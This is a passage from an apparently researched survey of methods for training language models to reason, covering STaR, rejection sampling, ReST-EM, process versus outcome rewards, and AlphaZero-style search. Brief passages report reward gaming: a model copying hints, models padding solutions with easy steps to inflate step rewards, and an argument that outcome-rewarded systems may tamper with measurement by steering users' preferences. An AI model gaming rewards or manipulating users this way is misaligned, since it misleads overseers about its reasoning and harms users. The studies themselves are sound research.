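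In STaR, replacing rationalization with sampling more solutions per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, produced final models that were consistently worse than those from the greedy loop alone. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and zero gives the greedy solution. Sampling more would be the natural way to find right answers to hard problems, but at these temperatures more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the scratchpads degenerated into nonsense.

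Random sampling harmed self-training in STaR because of the model's size, and this result did not hold for stronger models. The main follow-up papers all sampled at random, at temperatures of 0.7 or higher where they give a figure, and their models improved. Phan and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1, still saw right answers with wrong reasoning, but their model improved on most tasks anyway. They suggest that their base model was better than GPT-J and wrote sound rationales from the start.

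Rationalization, by contrast, proved unreliable. When some training examples included hints, Zelikman and colleagues found that the model learned to copy the hint. In one case it argued that people wait for flights at an airport but concluded "train station", the answer marked as correct. Phan and colleagues found the same problem in a separate model that they trained to write rationales when given the answer. It reasoned much as it would have without the answer, then inserted the correct one at the end.

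### Many samples in place of one

DeepMind ran a larger test of the same loop in late 2022, while comparing rewards for answers with rewards for steps. In August 2023, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba described a single-round version, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Meta's open LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then used the resulting models to generate 100 new solutions to each training problem. They discarded any solution with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Then they fine-tuned the pretrained model on the human and machine solutions together.

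This raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 35.9% to 41.7% and the 13-billion one from 43.0% to 49.1%, but the 33-billion model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). It had nearly memorised the training set. About 89 of its 100 solutions to each problem were right, but they contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations, and extra copies of a known solution taught the models little. The 7-billion model got only 53 right, with more than five distinct lists among them. Pooling the solutions of several models gave more variety and raised the 7-billion model to 49.3%.

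On this evidence, self-training helped weak models but stopped helping as they improved. Four months later, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, found the opposite. The researchers tested a method they called ReST-EM on PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time. They used harder problems, taken from the competition mathematics of MATH and the introductory programming tasks of APPS. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to every mathematics problem or 64 to every programming task. The researchers checked these against an answer key or test cases and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate. They then fine-tuned the original model on these alone, with no human solutions. They also dropped rationalization, which had produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning in early trials.

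The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for learning when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the reasoning that connects a question to its known answer. The expectation step samples solutions and weights them by their reward, and the maximisation step fits the model to the weighted solutions. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the same as filtering and fine-tuning. The one difference from standard reinforcement learning is that the model that writes the solutions stays fixed for a whole round. Singh and colleagues chose this because constantly sampling from a large model as it changes takes a lot of computation.

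On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.3 points and the smaller one 5.9. On APPS, they gained 6.4 and 5.6. The larger model gained slightly more on both, the opposite of Alibaba's result, probably because MATH still had many problems it could not reliably solve, whereas LLaMA-33B had little left to learn from GSM8K.

More importantly, Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2 did better when fine-tuned on model-written solutions than on human ones. They took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved correctly at least once, then fine-tuned one copy on a human solution to each problem and another on a model-written solution to each. Phan and colleagues reported a similar result on GSM8K in the same month. Their best self-taught model scored 77.9%, while one trained on the human solutions scored 58.6%. Phan and colleagues suspect that when a model imitates people, most of the training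 goes to style, because the wording of an argument takes far more information to specify than the argument itself.

The OpenAI researcher whom Rush and Ritter quote remembered much the same discovery. Two Google papers had made a version of it public by December 2023. The discovery was the opposite of what the GPT-J scores had suggested in 2022.

But the improvement soon leveled off. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, a second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that the models overfit the small training sets (7,500 problems for MATH and 2,342 for APPS). Repeating the loop still helped somewhat on MATH, since a single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%.

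### Using the wrong solutions

All these methods discard the model's failed attempts, but TRICE, by Phan and colleagues, makes use of them. It treats the rationale as a hidden variable and tries to maximise the log probability of the right answer. TRICE stores one rationale for each question, and at every training step the model writes a new one for each question in a small batch. If the new rationale leads to the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the model trains on the stored rationale again, provided that one led to the right answer, so a question stays in the training data once the model has solved it.

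The full version of TRICE also trains the model to make wrong rationales less probable. The weights depend on β, the model's current success rate. A right new rationale has weight 1 − β and a wrong one has −β, which is equivalent to subtracting the average reward. When the model succeeds 90% of the time, a success has weight 0.1 and a failure has −0.9, so each failure affects training more than each success.

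Phan and colleagues compared the methods on a medium-sized PaLM 2. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the question. On 27 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, TRICE averaged 72.8% and STaR 62.0%. On GSM8K, starting from the model's own rationales, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%. STaR had found no valid rationale for about a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, compared with about 1% for TRICE.

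STaR got stuck because its model memorised its own rationales. In the BIG-Bench runs, the model would reproduce a typical rationale word for word about 99% of the time on 19 of the 27 tasks. The next round of greedy decoding therefore returned the same rationales and added nothing new to the data.

The case for TRICE's added complexity is less clear. The paper's discussion lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE outperformed, but in its own results rejection sampling scored highest on GSM8K, at 77.9%. This simpler method draws four solutions per question at each step and trains on the correct ones. Fresh random samples seem to account for most of the advantage over STaR on that test.

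In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) instead used the wrong solutions to help train a verifier. They ran a STaR-like loop for three rounds with 16 samples per problem, training the generator on the right solutions and saving all solutions for the verifier. The verifier learned from pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem through direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. At test time, the verifier picked the best of 64 solutions. This combined the lines of work that began with OpenAI's verifiers and with STaR.

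With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verifier methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. V-STaR and the ordinary verifier both chose among 64 attempts at each problem, but self-training alone had only one, so that comparison is uneven. The 7-billion-parameter system beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K.

Most of V-STaR's improvement from round to round came from the verifier rather than the generator. A fourth round on programming problems added only 0.3 points. Accuracy stopped rising after about 16 samples per problem, much sooner than in OpenAI's 2021 system.

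### The right signal, but short chains

STaR had three of the five ingredients of a reasoning model: written reasoning, training on the model's own samples, and a reward from checkable answers. Press reports later linked it to OpenAI's secret project. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which like STaR trains only on solutions with right answers, was competitive with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. The paper attributes GRPO's main advantage to discarding questions on which every sampled answer is wrong. RAFT also discards those questions, because it keeps only solutions with right answers.

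If the signal was adequate, stale data is a plausible explanation for the early levelling off. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expert iteration draws 96 solutions to every training question before updating the model. PPO draws four solutions per question for a much smaller batch, trains on them, and samples again from the updated model. STaR worked in slow rounds like those of expert iteration, but with only one greedy solution per question, and the model had time to start memorising its data before the next batch.

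Hard problems also need more attempts than they got in these papers. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that when a model almost always fails on a question, it must draw many samples before one passes the filter. At a success rate of 1%, it needs 100 samples on average, and there is only a 28% chance that 32 samples, the budget in ReST-EM, will include a correct solution. With a few thousand training problems, many of them already solved or out of reach, the model had little left to learn from.

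More training of this kind would not obviously have produced o1, because STaR's chains of reasoning were short. On GSM8K, its solutions had the same number of calculation steps as the human ones in slightly more than half of cases, and were usually shorter in the rest. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, report that models other than the o1 series still wrote solutions about as long as people's on olympiad-style problems. They attribute this to the training text, because textbooks print finished proofs without the failed attempts behind them. A filter can only select from the solutions a model writes, so if none of them makes a mistake and then corrects it, the loop has no self-correction to reinforce. Xiang and colleagues propose running the STaR loop on search transcripts that include dead ends.

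Two of STaR's design choices also kept the reasoning close to its starting point. Every round began again from the original model, and Zelikman and colleagues generally kept the worked examples in. When they left the examples out of later rounds, the rationales drifted from the original style, which they saw might free the model from the examples' quality and difficulty. Removing both restraints and training all the weights of a large model for many rounds would have been a natural next experiment, but none of the four follow-up papers ran it, and Zelikman's own sequel, Quiet-STaR, turned to ordinary text instead.

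## Rewarding answers or rewarding steps, 2022 and 2023

STaR trained on every solution that ended in the right answer, including some that got there by bad reasoning. Judging each step would catch these, but it takes far more work than checking an answer. Two studies seem to disagree about whether the extra work helps, but they used feedback differently. In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that rewarding final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on human solutions. In May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that labels on steps worked much better than labels on answers. OpenAI used its labels only to choose among finished solutions, while DeepMind also used rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions.

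### How a process model scores a solution

An outcome reward model, such as OpenAI's 2021 verifier, learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer is right. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. If a five-line solution goes wrong in line three and ends in a wrong answer, the outcome model gets only the label "wrong" and has to learn from many other examples which lines tend to cause errors. The process model gets labels marking lines one and two as right and line three as wrong.

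Since a process model scores each step separately, comparing two solutions requires a rule for combining the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\text{step }t\text{ is correct}\mid Q,s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

Here Q is the question and s₁ to s_T are the steps. The product estimates the probability that no step is wrong, so one doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 gets 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.37, while one with three steps scored 0.90 each gets 0.73 and ranks higher. The product also penalizes long solutions, since 50 steps scored 0.98 each give only 0.36.

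### DeepMind's three training loops

Uesato and colleagues worked with a 70-billion-parameter base model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one mistake in the reasoning. To estimate trace error, people read 200 correctly answered solutions from each model.

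To train the process model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Because the dataset was small, the researchers started the process model from the outcome model's parameters.

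They then compared three training loops, all forms of expert iteration:

1. Final-answer rewards. The model writes 96 solutions to each problem, and only solutions with the right answer go into the training data. This is STaR without the hints.
2. Outcome-model rewards. The model writes 96 solutions, and the one that the outcome model scores highest goes into the training data.
3. Process-model rewards. The model writes 96 versions of the first step, and the process model picks one. The model then writes 96 versions of the second step, and so on until it reaches an answer or has written 15 steps.

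Each loop trains the model on the selected solutions and repeats for up to five rounds. The researchers reported the round that scored best on the test problems, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Some runs began with the base model and five worked examples, and others with a model fine-tuned on the human solutions in GSM8K.

| Training | Error with one attempt | Error with voting over 96 | Error when a reward model weights the votes |
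|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples only | 54.3% | 41.5% | 27.8% |
| Examples, then final-answer rewards | 36.4% | 23.5% | 16.6% |
| Examples, then outcome-model rewards | 31.5% | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.8% (outcome model), 14.1% (process model) |
| Human solutions, then final-answer rewards | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions, then outcome-model rewards | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
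| Human solutions, then process-model rewards | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

With majority voting, final-answer rewards cut the error rate from 41.5% to 23.5%, close to the 22.3% achieved by imitating human solutions. Uesato and colleagues emphasised how little supervision this needed, since an answer is one to four tokens long and a human solution takes hundreds.

The figures for a single attempt are more striking, though the paper emphasises them less. The model trained with final-answer rewards got 36.4% of the problems wrong, compared with 41.1% for the model trained to imitate human solutions. Eight months earlier, human solutions had produced the better scores in STaR on the same benchmark, and the two Google papers that favoured model-written solutions came a year later. DeepMind's comparison is not perfectly even, because the self-taught model could train on dozens of its own solutions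 to a problem, while the other had only one human solution to each.

The improvement over STaR's results also shows how much scale mattered. GPT-J trained with STaR got 89.3% of GSM8K problems wrong. DeepMind's model was more than ten times larger and used 96 samples per problem, compared with one for STaR.

### Why a learned judge did better than the answer key

Rewards from the outcome model worked better than rewards from the answer key. Under majority voting, the error was 18.8% with the outcome model and 23.5% with the answer key. This is surprising because the outcome model had learned only to predict whether a final answer would match the key. Uesato and colleagues found a likely explanation when they compared the model's judgments with human labels on steps. The model agreed with those labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels from its own training only 77% of the time.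 They suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. If so, the outcome model had learned to check reasoning despite training only on answers. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

Checking only the final answer can reward faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to find how many he needs for two days. It correctly multiplied six by two, but its stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day". For the model that began with worked examples and trained on final-answer rewards, the trace error was 19.8% with majority voting and 12.4% when the outcome model helped choose the solution. When the outcome model also supplied the training rewards, the trace error fell to 5.5%. The model that trained on human solutions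 and then on process-model rewards had a trace error of 3.8%.

These percentages are rough. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake, and 22.8% if only one did. DeepMind's paper also describes 12.4% as the best trace error for any model with final-answer rewards, but its own results include a trace error of 3.7% when the loop started from the model that had imitated human solutions. That is no worse than with step rewards. The bad reasoning came mainly from the model that had never trained on human solutions.

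The lowest final-answer error, 12.7%, came from training on human solutions and then on rewards from an outcome model. The previous record was 16.8%. Step rewards reached 12.9%, a difference of about three problems out of 1,319. A reader could also have concluded that reinforcement learning added little, because the best loop lowered the error only from 14.8% to 12.7% once the model had trained on human solutions and had an outcome model to help choose among 96 samples.

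### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues set out to repeat the comparison with a stronger base model, much more human feedback and harder problems. Three of them, Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman, had also worked on the 2021 verifier paper. The team started with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, and fine-tuned it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text.

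The generator, the model that wrote the solutions, also needed to put each step on its own line. To teach it this, the researchers had it solve training problems from MATH, kept the solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned it on them for one pass. This was essentially a round of STaR applied to a version of GPT-4, but the researchers used it only to teach the format and said they did not intend it to teach the generator new skills.

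People then labelled the generator's steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a public dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process model. Such a solution must contain at least one step that the process model has misjudged. The researchers needed so many problems that they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500.

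The generator wrote 1,860 solutions for each of these 500 problems. Picking the solution the process model scored highest solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process model led no matter how many solutions were sampled, and its lead grew as the number increased. Weighting the votes by its scores did not noticeably improve the results.

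The process model also did best on more than 220 questions from recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. With 100 samples per question, it solved 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting. The outcome model's small lead over voting came entirely from the competition problems. It did worse than voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, so its training on MATH answers did not carry over well.

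### The controlled comparison

The gap between 78.2% and 72.4% doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large and drawn at random, while the process model was trained on solutions the researchers had picked because they were misleading. Collecting enough human labels for a fair test would have cost too much.

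Lightman and colleagues solved this by using the large process model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models, built on base models trained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4, on identical sets of solutions labelled in three ways: by the large model's judgment of each step, by its judgment of the whole solution, and by the answer key.

Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, followed by whole-solution labels from the large model and then labels from the answer key. The large model's whole-solution labels beat the answer key because the model could reject a solution with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Step labels did better still because they also showed where the first mistake was. The researchers thought that MATH probably exaggerates the benefit of rejecting right answers with wrong reasoning,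 since it contains many problems where bad reasoning can reach the right answer. In a further test, picking deceptive solutions to label, as the researchers had for the human labellers, made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The experiment used step labels to train only the judge, and it did not train the generator with rewards. The paper calls such training "a natural next step" and says that leaving it out was intentional. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), was less careful. It opens by saying that OpenAI had trained a model to a new record "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Someone who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had shown step rewards to work in reinforcement learning.

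### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The only comparison both teams made was to use a process reward model and an outcome reward model to choose among solutions from the same generator. The process model did better in both cases. DeepMind's process model had an error of 14.1% and its outcome model 14.8%, a gap of 0.7 points, or about nine problems. OpenAI's gap was 5.8 points.

Harder problems account for part of this. DeepMind's labelled solutions average about six steps, while OpenAI's average nearly eleven, not counting steps after the first mistake. The longer a wrong solution is, the less it helps to know only that it went wrong somewhere. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a study by researchers at Peking University, DeepSeek and elsewhere, trained outcome and process models on the same solutions and found the same pattern. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the process model led by 1.4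 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the outcome model already scored 91.8% on GSM8K, which left little room for a lead.

The amount of labelling probably mattered as much. OpenAI had 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind and trained a stronger base model on them. DeepMind's process model was a lightly adjusted outcome model, so it is unsurprising that its process and outcome models performed alike.

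The largest difference is how the labels are used. At test time there is no answer key, so the system depends entirely on a learned judge to pick a solution. A better judge therefore raises the score, and OpenAI showed that step labels produce a better judge. During training there is an answer key, which reliably catches wrong answers but may accept bad reasoning. DeepMind's most important finding was about training with an answer key, which OpenAI's experiment did not address.

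"Process" also meant different things in the two papers. In DeepMind's comparison of 23.5% with 22.3%, the process-based method imitated human solutions and used no reward model. OpenAI compared two reward models and did not test a generator that learns from the answer key. The two headline results are therefore compatible, since they address different questions.

### Step labels without people

Human labelling limited both studies. In December 2023, *Math-Shepherd* replaced it with automatic labelling. To label a step, a second model, the completer, continues the solution from that step eight times. The step counts as good if any continuation reaches the right answer. Alternatively, a soft label records the share of continuations that succeed. If five of eight continuations succeed after line two of a solution and none succeed after line three, the soft labels are 0.625 and 0, and the mistake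 is presumably in line three.

The soft label estimates the chance of success from a point in the solution, which OpenAI's 2021 verifier had to learn to predict. *Math-Shepherd* measured this chance directly, which required 48 extra continuations for a six-step solution. The researchers checked 160 steps by hand and found that the yes-or-no labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations. More continuations made these labels less accurate, because a bad step had more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

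*Math-Shepherd* then used step rewards to train the generator, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. The researchers applied PPO to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and rewarded it after every step.

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an outcome model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
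| PPO with a process model | 84.1% | 33.0% |

This was the best public evidence of 2023 for step rewards in training, but the outcome rewards in the comparison came from a learned model rather than the answer key. The only method that used the key directly was one round of filtering with eight samples per question. The study therefore did not compare step rewards with PPO rewarded by a plain check of the answer, the simplest form of the reward that outsiders later inferred for o1.

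After PPO, the process model lost its lead over majority voting. Choosing solutions by the process model's score alone solved 41.1% of a 500-problem MATH test set, while majority voting solved 42.3%. The researchers suggest that the generator had become too strong for a process model trained on weaker solutions, a problem that doesn't arise when answers are checked against a key.

In June 2024, Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google greatly reduced the computation needed for automatic labelling. Their method, described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, uses binary search to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If one of them reaches the right answer, the first half is probably sound, and the search moves to the second half. Otherwise it moves to the first half. With 16 segments,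 this takes 4 checks instead of 16. The method also stores its continuations in a tree and searches them for further mistakes. It produced 15 million labels with the computation that the older method needed for 200,000, and the researchers trained on 1.5 million of them.

They reported that Gemini Pro, a Google model, improved from 51% to 69.4% on the same MATH test set. Most of that gain came from majority voting over 64 samples, which uses no step labels and reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes with the new process model added 2.2 points. Using a process model trained on PRM800K instead added 0.4, and using one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data added nothing.

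### Process rewards since 2025

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reported more difficulties with process models in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, which describes their work on the Qwen models at Alibaba. They trained their first process models on automatic labels for about 500,000 problems. When choosing among eight solutions to a problem, the best of these models averaged 65.5% over seven benchmarks, below the 66.2% achieved by majority voting. A model trained on PRM800K averaged 64.9%.

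Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to what the labels measure. Sampling continuations measures whether a solution can still succeed, while a process model is supposed to judge whether the latest step is correct. These judgments can differ when the model completing the solution recovers from a wrong step or makes a mistake after a correct one. The researchers tested this on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first mistake in a solution or confirm that there is none. Their process model scored 56.5 out of 100 when trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples, but 40.1 when trained on 860,000 automatically labelled ones. They got better results by keeping only examples where the sampling method and a second language model agreed on where the mistake was, which left about 40% of the data.

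By then the case for step rewards in training had weakened as well. DeepSeek, whose researchers had worked on *Math-Shepherd*, reported in January 2025 that process reward models had not significantly improved its reasoning model, R1. Four months later, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Is PRM Necessary?* whether models like R1 could judge steps anyway. On ProcessBench, R1 scored 83.5 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 83.7. The best dedicated process model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model the same size as QwQ, scored 49.3.

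The comparison favours reasoning models in one respect, since they can write out an analysis before they judge, while the process models score a solution in a single pass. But Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with answer-based rewards and tested it during training. Its ability to find mistakes rose together with its accuracy, and at first rose faster than accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. This resembles DeepMind's 2022 finding that training on answers alone also teaches a model something about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect to improve a judge's assessment of steps by rewarding only its verdict on the whole solution.

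Step rewards can also penalise self-correction. Suppose a model makes a mistake in line three, corrects it in line six and finishes with the right answer. A reward for the final answer gives the solution full marks. Under DeepMind's labelling rule, everything from line three on is incorrect. Under OpenAI's, the labels stop at line three, and a process model that detects the mistake will give the solution a low score, because the score is the product of each step's probability of being correct. The step labels of 2022 and 2023 would thus have discouraged self-correction, which is one of the habits that make a reasoning model.

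Step rewards are also easier to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off as most researchers now do. A check of the final answer is hard to cheat but gives only one signal per solution. A process model gives a signal for every step, but it is learned and makes errors. If the step rewards are summed, a model can increase its reward by adding easy steps that contribute nothing. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that process scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. It therefore uses the scores only to compare solutions with the same outcome, so that fluency can't help a wrong solution compete with a right one.

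Step judgments still help when combined in this way with a check of the answer. In *PRIME* (2026), adding a check of the reasoning to the answer-based reward raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model improved from 21.0% to 29.6%. Other researchers avoid separate step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the generator's latest solutions, which should keep the reward model from falling behind the generator, as *Math-Shepherd*'s did.

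DeepMind's concern that models can reach right answers through bad reasoning has outlasted the debate over which kind of reward makes answers more accurate. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that answer-based training can leave a model with written reasoning that a reader can't verify or that has little influence on the answer. Fine-tuning the model on a small set of good solutions first helped considerably. Similarly, in DeepMind's 2022 results, the model that hadn't been fine-tuned on human solutions had the worst trace errors.

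### The evidence a forecaster had in 2023

A reader who followed the news in 2023 would probably have expected step rewards to prevail, because OpenAI had released a large dataset and reported a record on a hard benchmark. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI improves GPT-4's mathematical reasoning with a new form of supervision* that the method could lead to better language models in general. Lightman's public talk on the work in July, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), has 23,000 views on OpenAI's forum. The less noticed DeepMind paper had stated in its abstract that supervising outcomes alone gave similar final-answer errors with fewer labels.

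People interested in AI safety also had reasons to favour step rewards. Uesato and colleagues argued that a system rewarded for results may learn to tamper with how people measure them, for instance by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its own merits, such influence earns no reward. OpenAI noted that safer methods can reduce performance, but said step supervision had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that it improved performance, at least in mathematics. These are good reasons to want step rewards, but they are not evidence that laboratories would find them the best way to train a capable model.

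Rewarding answers, however, took less human labelling. PRM800K took about 67 human labels for each problem it covered, while a problem with a known answer needs no further labelling, however many solutions the model writes and however much the model changes. Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and step feedback for the rest. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with good tests come close to having such a measure, and o1 later made its clearest gains on them.

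The DeepMind result alone would not have justified much confidence. Final-answer rewards did worst of the three loops it tested, and the problems were easy and the solutions short. No public study in 2023 used these rewards to train a model as strong as GPT-4 for more than a few rounds. OpenAI had said it would train the generator next, but it had not said which reward it would use.

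## AlphaZero-style search and self-play, 2021 to 2023

Reinforcement learning can only reward good solutions that a model already produces. In board games, DeepMind's AlphaZero produced better ones by using search to improve on a neural network's moves, then training the network on the improved moves. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tried to apply parts of this method to mathematics and language. Like AlphaZero, o1 appears to have learned from its own checked attempts, but there is no public evidence that it used AlphaZero's tree search or self-play.

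### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a randomly initialised network and gave the program no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its prediction of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search:

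1. From the current position, follow moves through the tree of positions examined so far. Prefer moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to high values, and that the search has seldom tried.
2. On reaching a new position, run the network to get its move probabilities and value.
3. Use that value to update the average for every move on the path.
4. Repeat this 800 times, then pick a move with a probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

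Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search begins mostly with the first move, finds that it leads to trouble, and shifts to the second. If it ends with 200, 560 and 40 visits, the search probabilities π are 25%, 70% and 5%. These are usually better than the network's first guess because they draw on 800 looks ahead. The program plays both sides of a game this way and records the result z. Training then minimises

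$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the predicted value towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search, and in the example it falls from 1.09 to 0.75 as they converge. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. After training, the next search starts from a better guess. This loop is expert iteration, which STaR also uses, but the expert here is much stronger.

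AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its neural network's evaluations made up for much less search.

Games suit search and self-play. A program can use the rules to work out exactly what follows from a move without playing it. The moves are few enough to list (AlphaZero's encoding of chess has 4,672 entries), and the rules determine who won. Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength, so the difficulty rises as the player improves. In a written argument, the next step could be any sentence, no rule determines whether a half-finished solution will succeed, and there is no opponent.

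AlphaZero combines three ideas that people often conflate when discussing language models. Search during play finds a better move in the current game. Training the network on the results of search makes the network itself stronger. Self-play keeps generating new positions to learn from. A language model can use any one of these without the others.

### The price of search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search at answer time helps in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training them all took about 500 hours of computation on consumer graphics cards. Jones stopped at 9×9 because the program MoHex plays perfectly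 up to that size, which provided a fixed standard for comparison.

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable rating by about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones pointed out that the same odds arise in a simpler contest, in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Each player in that contest is doing best-of-N sampling with a perfect judge, because only its highest number counts.

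All these networks had used a search of 64 positions per move. Jared Kaplan, who had led an influential 2020 study of how language models improve with scale, suggested a further experiment. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512 on the 9×9 board and looked for combinations of training and search that reached the same rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in test-time compute. Since 15 is about 10 to the power 1.2, players of equal strength lie on the line

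$$\log_{10}C_{\text{test}}\approx \text{constant}-1.2\,\log_{10}C_{\text{train}}$$

If that rate held over the whole range, 200 times as much training would replace a search of 512 positions.

Jones had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could substitute so easily for the other. Jones's explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The same reasoning applies to a language model. Using 15 times as much compute on one hard question adds little compared with a training run ten times as large, but doing so for every user's question could take more compute than the larger run.

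This is the closest public forerunner of the two compute plots OpenAI published with o1. It was weak evidence about language, however, because Hex gives the search exact rules and the gains from search levelled off for each trained network. Even in board games, scaling is not always smooth. Neumann and Gros (2024) found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that playing strength grew steadily with network size in Connect Four and Pentago, but that the largest networks played worse than smaller ones in Checkers and Oware. Games of Checkers and Oware tend to converge on a small set of endings, and the large networks got better at these common late positions but worse at the more important early ones.

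### Theorem proving with a perfect referee

Formal mathematics is more like a game than ordinary mathematics is. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, each step is a command called a tactic, and the software checks whether the finished proof is valid. Lean therefore rejects lucky guesses based on bad reasoning, which STaR could not filter out. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI used Lean to train a 774-million-parameter language model.

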